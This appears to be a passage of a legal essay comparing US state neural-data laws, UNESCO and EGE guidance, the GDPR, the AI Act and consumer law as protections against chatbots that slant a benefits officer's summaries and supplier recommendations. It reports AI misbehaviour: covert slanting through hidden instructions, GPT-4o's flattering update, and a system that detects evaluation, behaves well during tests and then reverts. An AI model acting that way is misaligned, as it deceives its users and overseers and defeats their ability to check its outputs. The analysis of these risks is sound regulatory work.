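| State | What counts | What falls outside | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Measurements of central or peripheral nervous activity that a device can process | Data that nobody uses, or means to use, to identify someone | The company needs consent first |
| California | Information generated by measuring central or peripheral nervous activity | Information inferred from non-neural sources | The person can tell the company to limit its use and disclosure |
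| Montana | Information that neurotechnology captures, or that comes from measuring central or peripheral nervous activity | Physical effects of nervous activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate | The company needs express consent, and separate consent for some further uses |
| Connecticut | Information generated by measuring central nervous activity | Signals from the peripheral nervous system | The company needs consent first |

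Connecticut's law covers data from the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord) but not from the peripheral nervous system (the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body). It therefore covers data from a headset that records brain waves, but not from a wristband that picks up the signals moving the wearer's hand. Solove (2026), in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, criticises such definitions as too narrow. He also argues that no definition of neural data can protect the privacy of the mind, because companies can learn so much about people's mental activity from other data.

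Colorado's legislature classed neural data as a type of biological data, and Horiuchi points out that this category covers only data used or intended for identification. A company that measures how well its customers concentrate usually knows who they are already, so it could argue that it doesn't use the data, or intend to use it, to identify them.

The protections also differ when a person does nothing. In Colorado and Connecticut, a company needs her consent before it can use her neural data. In California, it can use the data until she tells it to stop, and she has the right to stop it only if it uses the data to infer something about her.

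Connecticut also lets people see the inferences a company has drawn from their personal data, neural or not. If the benefits officer used her chatbot there as a private customer, she could ask what the provider had inferred about her, but this right would not cover how the provider had instructed the chatbot.

California has since moved to regulate neural data in the workplace. A Russian news report, АПН's *Калифорнийские законодатели пытаются не дать нейроинтерфейсам превратиться в инструмент постоянного контроля людей* (2026), describes the bill AB 1883 as of August 2026. It would bar employers from using AI surveillance to recognise or predict workers' emotions, or to collect data on their nervous activity, with exceptions for safety and a few special purposes such as defence work. Johnson's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* (2026) reports that companies, lawmakers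 and unions were all trying to shape the rules. By November, Morrison & Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) said that California "breaks new ground" in regulating neural data in workplace surveillance. This suggests that the bill became law, though its wording may have changed after August.

There is no federal equivalent of these state laws. The Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, which three Democratic senators introduced in September 2025, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, study neural data and related information such as eye movements, and then recommend how to regulate them. Antonopoulos's November 2026 overview, *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy*, still describes federal protection as a matter for separate agencies using their general powers. If Congress does not pass the bill before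 its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The FTC's general powers might help the officer more than a neural-data law would. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive trade practices, and a company can deceive its customers without using any data about them. If a provider advertised its chatbot as neutral but secretly instructed it to favour official recommendations, the FTC could investigate whether the advertising was deceptive. The case would be harder if the provider had made no such promise. The agency also has to prove each case separately.

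### The same score from a headset and from writing

Horiuchi's example of the job applicant scored as emotionally unstable can also test the American laws. In one version, the score comes from a wearable device, and in the other, it comes from her writing and old online posts. Everything else is the same, including the score's accuracy, the hiring decision and how long the employer keeps the score.

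In California, the recordings from the wearable count as neural data. The score probably does too, because the state's definition excludes only information inferred from non-neural sources. The applicant can therefore tell the employer to limit its use of the score.

The score from her writing does not count as neural data, but California's privacy act still covers it. The act treats inferences about a person's psychological trends as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile. She can ask the company to show her the score, correct it or delete it. The main additional right the applicant with the wearable has in California is to limit the use of neural data.

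In the other states, she may gain even less. The privacy laws of Colorado and Connecticut do not protect people as job applicants, and in Colorado the employer could also argue that it never used the recordings to identify anyone. Montana's consent rules would apply most clearly to the company that made the recordings. None of the three states' neural-data rules covers the score from her writing.

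Horiuchi correctly warns that an employer could avoid neural-data laws by switching from brain signals to text. But the warning makes the laws sound stronger than they are, because outside California they often require little of employers.

European law separates the two cases differently. Data-protection law may treat both scores as personal data, but the European Commission's view is that the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work does not cover written text.

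An employer might well be tempted to use a personality score based on text, even though such scores are poor evidence. In a study that Horiuchi cites, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated five personality traits from people's old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings of themselves, which means they account for only about 8% (0.29 squared) of the variation in those ratings. An employer who rejected everyone with a bad score would reject many people whose own ratings gave no cause for concern.

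*Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) proposes a broader category, "cognitive biometrics", to close part of this gap. It would cover neural and other bodily data from which devices can infer what someone thinks, feels or intends. A stress score based on a smartwatch's heart readings would then get the same protection as one based on brain waves, and legislators would have no reason to leave out pupil dilation, as Montana's did.

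The category fits the applicant's writing less well. Her typing rhythm might count as a measurement of her body, but an opinion she posted online five years ago is hard to describe as biometric.

### UNESCO's wider scope

The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. Its scope does include writing. UN News (2025) describes such a recommendation as non-binding guidance on which countries can base their own policies, so the applicant could not sue an employer for ignoring it.

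UNESCO's recommendation may still influence binding law. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* suggests that legislators could use the recommendation as a starting point and regulators could cite it when enforcing existing privacy laws. UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI partly inspired the EU's AI Act.

Paragraph 17 applies the Recommendation's principles to neural data and to "indirect neural" and non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. A guide from three UNESCO national commissions gives eye tracking, heart rate variability and skin conductance as examples. All three come from the body, but Horiuchi reads paragraph 17 as covering both versions of the applicant's score.

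In paragraphs 85 and 86, UNESCO asks states to consider treating all these data as sensitive personal data. The paragraphs also address three commercial practices: requiring people to provide the data to get a product or service, sharing the data without a proper legal basis or explicit opt-in, and using them for targeted advertising without informed consent. The first matters because a right to refuse gives little protection to someone who cannot do without the service.

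The workplace provisions cover more than privacy. According to the guide, employers should introduce neurotechnology only after consulting workers and deciding together with them, and each worker should have to opt in and be free to opt out at any time. The Recommendation gives workers these rights only over neurotechnology. If a similar rule covered chatbots, the benefits officer could refuse one that her agency wanted her to use, and she would have a say in which tools the agency chose.

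The Recommendation's provisions on manipulation are also narrower than paragraph 17. According to Inside Privacy's summary, states should ban the use of neural data in recommender systems for manipulative purposes and restrict its use for "nudging" (steering people's choices without forbidding any option). They should also prohibit companies from using neurotechnology to market products to people while they sleep. A chatbot can nudge the officer without neural data by playing down a hospital letter. The Recommendation therefore covers many more ways of learning about someone's mind than of changing it.

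One provision, paragraph 122, does mention a harm that overseers face. It recommends an oversight mechanism for neurotechnology in education to address risks such as dependency and "de-skilling". A country could write a similar rule for the chatbots its public agencies use. The evidence from colonoscopy, though mixed, would give it a reason to measure how well staff perform unaided.

An August 2026 report by the UN Secretary-General, also non-binding, recommends that states ban coercive uses of neurotechnology in their justice systems, such as brain-based lie detection (Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026)).

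### Regulating guesses without calling them facts

UNESCO's text does not specify who would have to do what when a company infers someone's mental state. A law could address this by creating a protected category called "mental data" that includes both of the applicant's scores. Horiuchi objects that if the law classifies the scores as data about her mind, people may take them as facts about her, when they may be little better than guesses.

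A score from brain signals can also be a weak guess about what someone is thinking or feeling. Many mental processes can activate the same brain region, so activity there does not prove that a particular one is occurring. Facial expressions are no more conclusive, because the same movement can accompany different emotions in different settings and cultures.

Horiuchi bases this objection on the weakness of the science, not on a case in which a privacy law gave a bad score more authority. Employers can also overrate a score without encouragement from the law. But the objection is easy to accommodate, since legislators can regulate the score without stating whether it is accurate.

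Horiuchi therefore proposes to regulate "attributions". An output counts as one if it meets three conditions:

1. Technology produces it or substantially shapes it.
2. Someone presents or uses it as evidence of how a person thinks, feels, intends or is disposed to behave.
3. Someone could reasonably link it to that person.

The employer could not avoid the rules by renaming the score an "engagement" rating, because they apply according to how the score is actually used. The rules would not cover a spelling assistant unless its provider turned the user's history into, for example, a profile of depression. A score would not be valid just because the rules covered it, and a court could still refuse to consider it.

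The duties accumulate over three stages, which Horiuchi calls input, attribution and use. At the input stage, before any score exists, those who collect the applicant's writing must tell her what they are doing and take no more than they need. They must not secretly design questions to draw out signs of instability. Once there is a score, whoever holds it must let her see and correct it, restrict who receives it and keep a record of how it was produced. The record should show, for example, whether anyone had tested the method on job applicants or only on clinic patients.

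When the employer uses the score to decide whether to hire her, it must have evidence that the score works for that purpose and a human reviewer with the authority to depart from the score. Complying at a later stage does not excuse an earlier breach, so her consent to the use of the score would not excuse trick questions.

Seven questions determine how strict the duties are. Because the score affects a job, both versions fall into the highest of three tiers. An ordinary headset adds nothing to the employer's duties, but an implant would add to them, as would a device that could act on the applicant's brain in response to what it measured. If the employer secretly scored her, the scheme would probably forbid the scoring in both versions, because it would combine secrecy, a highly sensitive trait and a major decision.

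The scheme treats inaccurate and accurate scores as separate problems. An inaccurate score can keep an applicant from getting a job she would have done well. An accurate one can reveal a weakness that someone else then exploits, so making the technology more accurate reduces the first danger but increases the second. The scheme therefore needs accuracy tests to keep useless scores out of circulation and privacy rules to do the same for revealing ones.

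Horiuchi acknowledges that nobody has tested the thresholds between tiers. Terms such as "substantial disadvantage" also allow companies to classify themselves favourably. A country without competent reviewers would get little from the scheme.

The scheme would help the man whose benefits were at stake if the recommending system had labelled him "unlikely to cooperate" because he missed his appointment. The label attributes a disposition to him and affects his income, which Horiuchi's rules would probably treat as seriously as a job. The agency would have to show that the label was valid for this purpose, let him challenge it, and have it reviewed by someone who could overrule it.

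In this agency, that person is the benefits officer. His protection would depend on her independent judgment, but the scheme does nothing about a slanted summary that keeps her from noticing page 40.

### Influence without inference

The summary isn't covered because it contains no claim about the officer's mind. The provider could affect her judgment in several ways, and only some of them require knowing anything about her.

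| What the provider does | Is there an inference about the officer? | Would Horiuchi's scheme apply? |
|---|---|---|
| It labels her as easily persuaded when tired | Yes | Yes |
| It secretly slants her drafts more when it infers that she is tired | Yes | Yes, and it would probably forbid this |
| It trains the chatbot on many users' ratings, and the chatbot becomes more flattering | No, unless it also profiles her | No |
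| It gives every user's chatbot the same slanted instruction | No | No |

The case in the third row resembles what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. Privacy law can govern how a provider collects and stores each user's ratings. But once those ratings have helped train the model to flatter, everyone who uses it gets flattering answers, including an officer who has never rated one.

A rule that covered every source of data would still miss the last two rows, which may be the more powerful forms of influence. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, tailoring arguments to the individual increased persuasion far less than switching to a newer version of GPT-4o. This suggests that a provider could give up its profiles to comply with strict limits on inference, slant every answer the same way, and lose little of its influence.

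CFG's *Cognitive integrity is the next frontier in AI governance* makes a related criticism of age limits on social media, which change who is exposed but "not what they are exposed to". Similarly, limits on inference change what the provider knows about the officer without affecting what she reads.

Another approach is to regulate conduct. Horiuchi considers this the most serious alternative to a rule based on attributions, and thinks it should prevail wherever legislators can define the harmful act directly and say who is responsible for it. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) also favours rules based on use, but because they would protect basic research. Unlike a rule about how companies use neurodata, a ban on covert manipulation could apply where no neurodata is involved, so it could cover an instruction that is the same for everyone.

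The provider would clearly be responsible in the officer's case, because it wrote the instruction. Defining the harmful act is harder, because every summary leaves something out, and one written in good faith may also miss the hospital letter. Legislators could base the rule on the provider's intention, but it would not cover an accidental slant like the flattery in GPT-4o. Basing it on the effect would require someone to measure that effect.

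### From data to infrastructure

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), which advises the European Commission, also considers a focus on data too narrow. In its statement of 8 September 2026, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*, the EGE asks regulators to look at "neuro-AI infrastructures". These are the systems through which companies collect and reuse neurodata to build AI-powered neurotechnology. They include devices, models, cloud services, interfaces and business practices.

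This approach would suit the officer's problem, because a regulator could examine the infrastructure behind a chatbot, including its training, hidden instructions and updates, without any data about her. The EGE also recognises that such systems can shape thinking as well as reveal it, and is concerned about technology that adapts to people and influences them through continuous feedback.

But the statement does not cover her chatbot. It defines neuro-AI as systems that combine AI with neurotechnology, and mentions large language models only as a comparison, describing them as systems that draw on and shape their users' language, thoughts, emotions and preferences. The EGE says many of the capabilities it discusses are still unevenly developed. Chatbots are already in everyday use, so their influence is much less hypothetical.

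The recommendations have the same limit. According to the summary in *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026), the EGE wants stronger protection for neurodata and the inferences drawn from them, and safeguards where such data affect important decisions about people. It also wants responsible development of large AI models trained on brain data, more public capacity to govern these infrastructures, and a review of whether EU law is adequate for neuro-AI. Such a review could find gaps in the rules for headsets without examining who checks the hidden instructions of a text-only chatbot.

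The EGE addressed a subject closer to the officer's case on 16 November 2026, in a joint statement on AI in general with the Commission's chief scientific advisors. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports that the statement calls for "meaningful human oversight" and for independent capacity to evaluate models. Independent evaluators could give a chatbot the same benefits file several hundred times, count how often the hospital letter appeared in the summary, and repeat the test after every update. The officer has forty claims waiting and cannot do this herself, and deleting all the data the provider holds about her would not tell her how often the letter is left out.

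## A steered answer under European data protection and AI law

Independent tests can show that a chatbot leans one way, but the provider has to correct it only if the law requires it. European law treats the same slant differently depending on how the provider produced it.

Suppose the benefits agency also pays for wheelchairs. Its AI system picks a supplier for each claimant who needs one, and the officer must approve or change the choice. For the man recovering from surgery, the system picks a company called Alder. The officer asks her chatbot to compare Alder with a rival, Birch. The chatbot recommends Alder and accurately describes its wide range and long experience, but leaves out that Birch charges less and delivers four days sooner.

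The provider could have produced this recommendation in four ways:

- Trained slant: during training, the provider rewarded answers that favoured Alder, so the model now favours it for every user.
- Instructed slant: a hidden instruction tells the model to recommend Alder whenever it plausibly can.
- Tailored slant: the model has the same instruction and also uses its memory of the officer. She has often complained about paperwork, so it stresses Alder's short order form.
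- Anxiety slant: the model has the same instruction and infers from her messages that she is afraid of making a mistake. It dwells on the blame she might face if a less familiar supplier let a claimant down.

### What data-protection rights would change

The EU's main data-protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). CFG traces part of the GDPR's background to a 1983 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which reasoned that people may stop exercising their freedoms if they cannot know what information others hold about them. A law with that origin is better suited to controlling what a company knows about a person than what the company tells that person.

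The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person. The officer's conversations are personal data in all four versions, so she always has some rights. She can ask the provider for a copy of her data and an explanation of what the data is used for (access), tell it to stop certain uses (objection), and in many cases make it delete the data (erasure).

| Version | Personal data behind the slant | What access would show her | What objection and erasure would achieve |
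|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | None about her | Her conversations and account details | Her history disappears and the slant stays |
| Instructed | None | Her conversations and account details | Her history disappears and the slant stays |
| Tailored | Stored notes about her | The notes and their purpose | The tailoring stops, but the chatbot still favours Alder |
| Anxiety | An inference about her state of mind | The inference, if the provider stored it | The provider stops exploiting her fear, but the chatbot still favours Alder |

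If the slant comes from training or a hidden instruction, she could use every one of these rights and still get the same recommendation. The instruction is about Alder rather than her, so the provider does not have to include it in a copy of her data.

Her rights give her more protection against the tailored slant. If Alder pays for the promotion, the provider is probably using her data for direct marketing, and she can stop that without giving a reason. If the provider uses her data for another purpose and relies on "legitimate interests", it can reject her objection if it has compelling grounds. But even a successful objection would still leave her with an instructed slant. Since personal details added little to a chatbot's persuasiveness in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, she may be almost as likely to choose Alder as before.

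The GDPR is strictest about a slant based on the officer's anxiety, because it gives health data extra protection. An inference that the officer has an anxiety disorder would probably count as health data, though an inference that they are nervous about one decision might not. If the chatbot favoured Alder only when a user seemed afraid, a successful objection would remove the slant altogether.

However, she might have trouble finding out about the inference. A chatbot can adapt to a nervous user during a conversation without storing the word "anxious", so an access request might reveal nothing. Horiuchi's proposed rules would cover this case, because they treat even an "adaptive state" of the system as an attribution if the system uses it as evidence of what someone feels. Erasing the inference would not help for long, because the model could draw the same conclusion from her next message.

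The best GDPR argument against the trained and instructed slants relies on companies' more general duty to process personal data fairly and transparently. The chatbot has to process what the officer typed to answer her, and a data-protection authority could argue that using her question to promote Alder without telling her is unfair. Authorities can order a company to change its processing, so this argument might lead to the removal of the slant itself. But it stretches a rule about handling data to cover the content of an answer. It would also be weaker for someone who asked the same question anonymously, although the answer would mislead that person just as much.

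In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. As drafted, they would make it easier for companies to train AI on personal data without consent. They would also let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might use the second change to refuse a request from someone who wanted to find out whether its chatbot had misled her. Neither change would give the officer a remedy if the chatbot slanted its answers without using data about her.

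### Rainey's case for relying on data protection

Rainey (2023), in *Neurorights as Hohfeldian Privileges*, argues that careful use of data law can protect the mind and that new human rights are the wrong tool. He starts from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld's distinction between claim-rights and privileges. A claim-right places a matching duty on another person. Someone who has only a privilege may do something, and nobody has a right to stop her, but nobody has a duty not to interfere.

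Rainey thinks mental integrity and cognitive liberty can only be privileges. If they were claim-rights, everyone would have a duty not to interfere with anyone else's thinking. A teacher who corrected a student's logic might breach that duty, and so might a friend who corrected a mistake about a bus route. People normally protect their minds by weighing what others tell them, without help from a court.

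Rainey argues that legislators should regulate the data that brain devices depend on, because the risks arise through that data. The devices record brain signals, and software uses the recordings to predict mental states or guide stimulation. This is his reply to the concern that brain devices seem to escape this protection because people can't use argument to resist an electrode.

This argument is fairly strong for brain devices, although some implants deliver a fixed current without reading the brain. Rainey did not apply it to chatbots, where it works for only some of the four versions. Data-protection law could stop the provider from exploiting the officer's fear and remove the personalisation from the tailored slant, but it gives her no reliable way to remove the trained or instructed slant. The law governs personal data, and the instruction to favour Alder contains none, so it would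 not be enough for a defender to answer that a model and its instructions are data too.

The ordinary defences that Rainey trusts also work less well here. He says people decide how seriously to take someone partly by judging that person's knowledge and attitude towards them, but a hidden instruction conceals the attitude. Rainey also uses Paul Grice's example of a teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The reader understands that the student is weak because the teacher has so obviously left out everything that matters. The chatbot's omission gives the officer no such clue, because she doesn't know Birch's delivery time and so cannot notice that it is missing.

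Besides relying on data law, Rainey expects existing rules against coercion and manipulation to deal with abuses. If those rules were good enough, his overall position could hold despite the slants that training and instructions introduce into answers.

### The techniques that the AI Act bans

Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans some forms of manipulation whether or not they use personal data. Its first prohibition, Article 5(1)(a), applies to an AI system if three conditions hold together:

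1. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take one they would not otherwise have taken.
3. This causes significant harm to them, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

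Subliminal techniques work outside a person's awareness. The European Commission's examples include "misdirection", in which a system draws attention to some content so that people overlook other content. The chatbot does something close to this when it mentions Alder's range and leaves out Birch's delivery time. But the other examples are mostly things like images flashed too fast to see, and Elizalde Carranza, in *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, says that "subliminal" usually refers to a stimulus below the threshold of awareness. The officer consciously reads every word of the recommendation, so a court might not call it subliminal.

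Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The chatbot's statements are true, but under consumer law accurate information can still mislead because of how a company presents it. The European Commission draws on consumer law for guidance on this part of the Act.

The instructed slant probably fits best under purposeful manipulation, which the guidelines define as a technique that is designed, or objectively aims, to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice. The provider does not have to intend harm. The category also includes influences that people know about but cannot resist, which matters because warnings and labels gave people little protection in the book experiment.

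A trained slant counts in the same way if the provider created it on purpose. The ban can also apply to unintended manipulation. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model that learns to manipulate because this earns it better ratings from people during training. An update like the flattering version of GPT-4o could therefore fall within the ban if it also met the other conditions. But the guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions, so a provider that tested for slants and missed one might fall outside the ban.

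For the tailored slant, the guidelines mention messages that a system adapts to someone's personal data, but it is unclear whether stressing a short order form goes beyond ordinary sales talk. The anxiety slant is the clearest of the four, because the European Commission describes a very similar practice as manipulation. In that example, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy.

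Another example of deception is a system that learns to recognise when someone is evaluating it, behaves well during the test and then returns to its old behaviour. Independent evaluators who gave such a chatbot the same file several hundred times would find nothing wrong. The guidelines say the Act may prohibit such a system if significant harm is reasonably likely.

### When a decision is no longer informed

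The second condition excludes minor influences. Authorities would normally ask how the technique affects an average member of the target group, but they can consider the effect on a particular person if the manipulation is highly personal. They do not have to prove that the technique changed anyone's decision, as long as it is capable of doing so.

An experiment could help to show a substantial effect, as the one by Salvi and colleagues did for sponsored books. Similar results for wheelchair suppliers would give a regulator good evidence. The European Commission also says that an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. The officer cannot understand this if the provider hides the instruction.

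Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's vulnerabilities, without requiring proof that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was appreciably worse. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone can experience it, and ordinary anxiety would presumably be excluded for the same reason. A long-term anxiety disorder might count as a disability. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can also qualify, so a claimant who used the same chatbot might have protection that the officer lacks.

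### Small harms and large numbers

Article 5 also covers harm to people other than the person the system manipulates, an advantage the proposed rights over one's own mind lack. The officer may suffer no harm from choosing Alder, but the man who waits four more days for his wheelchair is "another person" under the Act.

His harm must also be significant. The European Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, but says that bruises or temporary discomfort are usually too minor. Four days of inconvenience would probably not be enough. The harm would be significant if he lived alone and broke his hip while trying to manage without the wheelchair.

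The condition also creates a problem when slanted answers harm many people slightly. Suppose they lead ten million people to overpay by €3 each. The favoured sellers gain €30 million, but no buyer loses enough to care. The guidelines say that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant in each case". These passages suggest that large numbers can make a serious harm worse but cannot turn trivial losses into a significant harm.

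The Act itself leaves more room for argument, because it refers to significant harm to a "group of persons". A court could treat ten million overcharged buyers as one group that has lost €30 million. But the European Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because it regards breaking them as the most serious interference with other people's freedoms and because the fines are the highest in the Act.

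A small risk of serious harm is different from a small harm. Suppose slanted recommendations delay a million people's wheelchairs by four days, and one person in 10,000 has a bad fall as a result. Nearly everyone is only inconvenienced, but about a hundred people are seriously injured. The provider could foresee such injuries without knowing who would suffer them, so a regulator could argue that significant harm was reasonably likely. The regulator would still need evidence linking the falls to the slant, which would be hard to collect because the provider keeps its instructions secret.

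Small effects on one person may also add up. The guidelines mention cumulative effects and note that psychological harm can build up before anyone sees it. They list reduced cognitive capacities among the possible effects of an addictive game on children, but they do not list an overseer's loss of independent judgment as a harm in itself. If the officer slowly stopped noticing bad recommendations, a regulator would probably have to show what that did to her or to the claimants.

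A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone who suspects a breach, including the man, can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. But he would have to suspect a hidden instruction in a chatbot he never used. FPF's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also describes the supervision system as highly fragmented.

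Elizalde Carranza concludes that the AI Act may make neurorights unnecessary, because it already regulates the AI inside most modern brain devices. The Act also does more about chatbots than the neurorights of 2017, which applied only to neurotechnology. But it permits much manipulation that causes no serious harm. The minimal right to mental integrity that Ligthart defends would not require any harm, so the Act does not fully replace it.

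### Consumer law and the Digital Fairness Act

Consumer law is stricter about small losses. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies from misleading or pressuring consumers in ways likely to make them buy things they would not otherwise buy. The European Commission notes that the directive has no threshold of significant harm. It also does not depend on personal data, so it can apply to all four versions.

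Suppose a woman buying a wheelchair for her father asks the same chatbot for advice. If Alder had paid the provider to favour it, a regulator would only need to show that the answer was likely to mislead an average consumer into choosing Alder. An overcharge of €3 could be enough. The directive also bans search results that conceal a payment for a higher ranking, and a regulator could argue that a chatbot's recommendation is a form of search result.

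The directive would not protect the benefits officer, because it covers only people acting outside their trade or profession. The AI Act protects people at work, but only against significant harm. A chatbot can therefore give an overseer a modestly slanted answer without breaking either law, even though the same answer to a shopper would be unlawful.

A new law may soon replace the directive. The European Commission announced its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act in *Making your online experience fairer* (2026), published on 11 November. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the Act would replace the directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission could then investigate some large infringements itself and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

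The proposal's Article 10 would forbid any trader to design or operate an online interface in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The existing ban on manipulative interfaces in the EU's Digital Services Act covers only online platforms. Article 10 could apply to a chatbot, though a provider might argue that the ban concerns buttons and menus rather than the content of answers. The Commission could add specific practices to a blacklist without new legislation, so it might list hidden promotion by chatbots.

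An anxious shopper would gain some protection too. In assessing vulnerability, authorities could consider any "misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". This is broader than the AI Act's list and could include a recent bereavement. A separate article would ban advertising based on profiles that use sensitive data, such as health data. But EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a more general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, which the proposal's article on targeted advertising omits. That article would therefore not cover an advertiser who exploited ordinary nervousness, though the ban on manipulative interfaces might.

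The proposal's effect on AI that acts for a shopper is less clear. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* (Dolejš) lists AI shopping agents among the things it would regulate. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether it would protect consumers well in that area. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after becoming law. Even then, they would protect only consumers, so they would not help the officer.

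### Why the right to mental integrity does not bind the provider

Article 3 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their physical and mental integrity. It does not require significant harm and is not limited to consumers, which could help the officer. But Article 51 addresses the Charter's rights to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, not to private companies.

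Fundamental rights traditionally limit public power. When legislators want companies to respect the same values, they normally pass laws that state what a company must do, who checks that it complies and what happens if it doesn't. Article 3 states none of this for chatbots. Rainey observes that the article's more detailed provisions concern medicine and biology, where they require free and informed consent. A provider could not tell from these provisions how much influence on a user is too much.

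The Court of Justice has made a few exceptions. It has let people rely directly on the Charter against private employers in cases about discrimination and paid leave, because it considered those rights complete enough to apply without further legislation. Mental integrity would be a much harder case, because the Court would first have to decide which influences violate it.

The right can still affect companies indirectly. CFG argues that Charter rights justify new legislation and guide courts when the wording of that legislation is unclear. A court could rely on Article 3 of the Charter to find that an overseer's lasting loss of judgment was a "significant harm" under the AI Act. The Charter might also bind the benefits agency directly, as a public body, if the agency had written the hidden instruction itself while carrying out its duties under the AI Act.

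### Would a wider ban outlaw ordinary persuasion?

Legislators could close much of the gap by removing Article 5's requirement of significant harm. Critics could reply that advertisers, campaigners and teachers all try to change people's decisions. They could add that a ban on harmless influence would leave regulators to decide which of them may continue. Rainey's friend at the bus stop makes the same point.

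However, the condition about techniques already protects most ordinary persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims, accurate, and supportive of people's ability to judge for themselves, whereas manipulation is usually covert. Even without the harm condition, a friend could still lawfully say openly what she thinks and why, and a company could still run an advertisement that looks like one.

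Consumer law suggests that courts can ban misleading influence without banning persuasion in general. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has never required significant harm, and companies still advertise. However, it is a narrower law, covering commerce but not political or moral opinions.

A wider ban would still have drawbacks. Article 5 allows one of the guidelines' examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because serious harm is unlikely. Without the harm condition, its provider would probably need users' informed consent first. The line between persuasion and manipulation is also less clear than the guidelines suggest. They describe persuasion as aligning the interests of both sides, but plenty of lawful advertising mainly benefits the seller. Providers also could not obey a ban on all undisclosed slants, because every model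 has tendencies that its provider has not discovered.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Legislators could forbid providers to conceal instructions or training meant to put the provider's interests, or a paying third party's, ahead of the user's. This would cover all four ways of favouring Alder if the provider did it on purpose. It would protect the officer at work, and nobody would have to wait for a claimant to fall. It would not affect teachers, newspapers or labelled advertisements.

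It would not cover accidental slants, and a provider could comply by disclosing the promotion. The book experiment suggests that disclosure would do little to help an officer already reading the recommendation. Disclosure could help her agency more, since the agency could read the notice before buying and choose a chatbot that did not promote Alder.

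## The AI Act's requirement of human oversight

Even if every hidden slant were banned, the officer might still be unable to judge the system she oversees. Article 14 of the AI Act addresses this task directly by requiring effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* explains that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, so the recommending system would count as high-risk.

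### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly binds the company that makes the recommending system. The Act calls this company the "provider", but this section calls it the "maker" to avoid confusion with the provider of the officer's chatbot. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the current text.

Under paragraph 1, the maker must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. Under paragraph 3, the oversight measures must fit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The maker can build them in, for example by displaying how uncertain a recommendation is, or specify measures for the agency to carry out, such as a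 second reading of certain files.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, as far as is "appropriate and proportionate". The officer's chatbot affects most of these abilities.

| What the overseer must be able to do | How the officer's chatbot can affect it |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | A summary without the hospital letter hides the anomaly |
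| (b) Stay aware that people tend to over-rely on the system's output | The clause does not mention over-reliance on a separate assistant |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She may adopt the chatbot's interpretation |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She can still do this but may see no reason to |
| (e) Intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar | No effect |

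The list covers three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Clauses (d) and (e) give the officer causal power, (a) and (c) give her epistemic access, and (b) supports her self-control. The list does not address the fourth condition, her intentions, which the maker could hardly control.

Clause (b) is the weakest of the five. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) questions whether the law should require only awareness of automation bias, when a system's design and the overseer's working conditions also cause it. The DeepMind study supports this doubt, because its fact-checkers over-relied on the AI despite several warnings.

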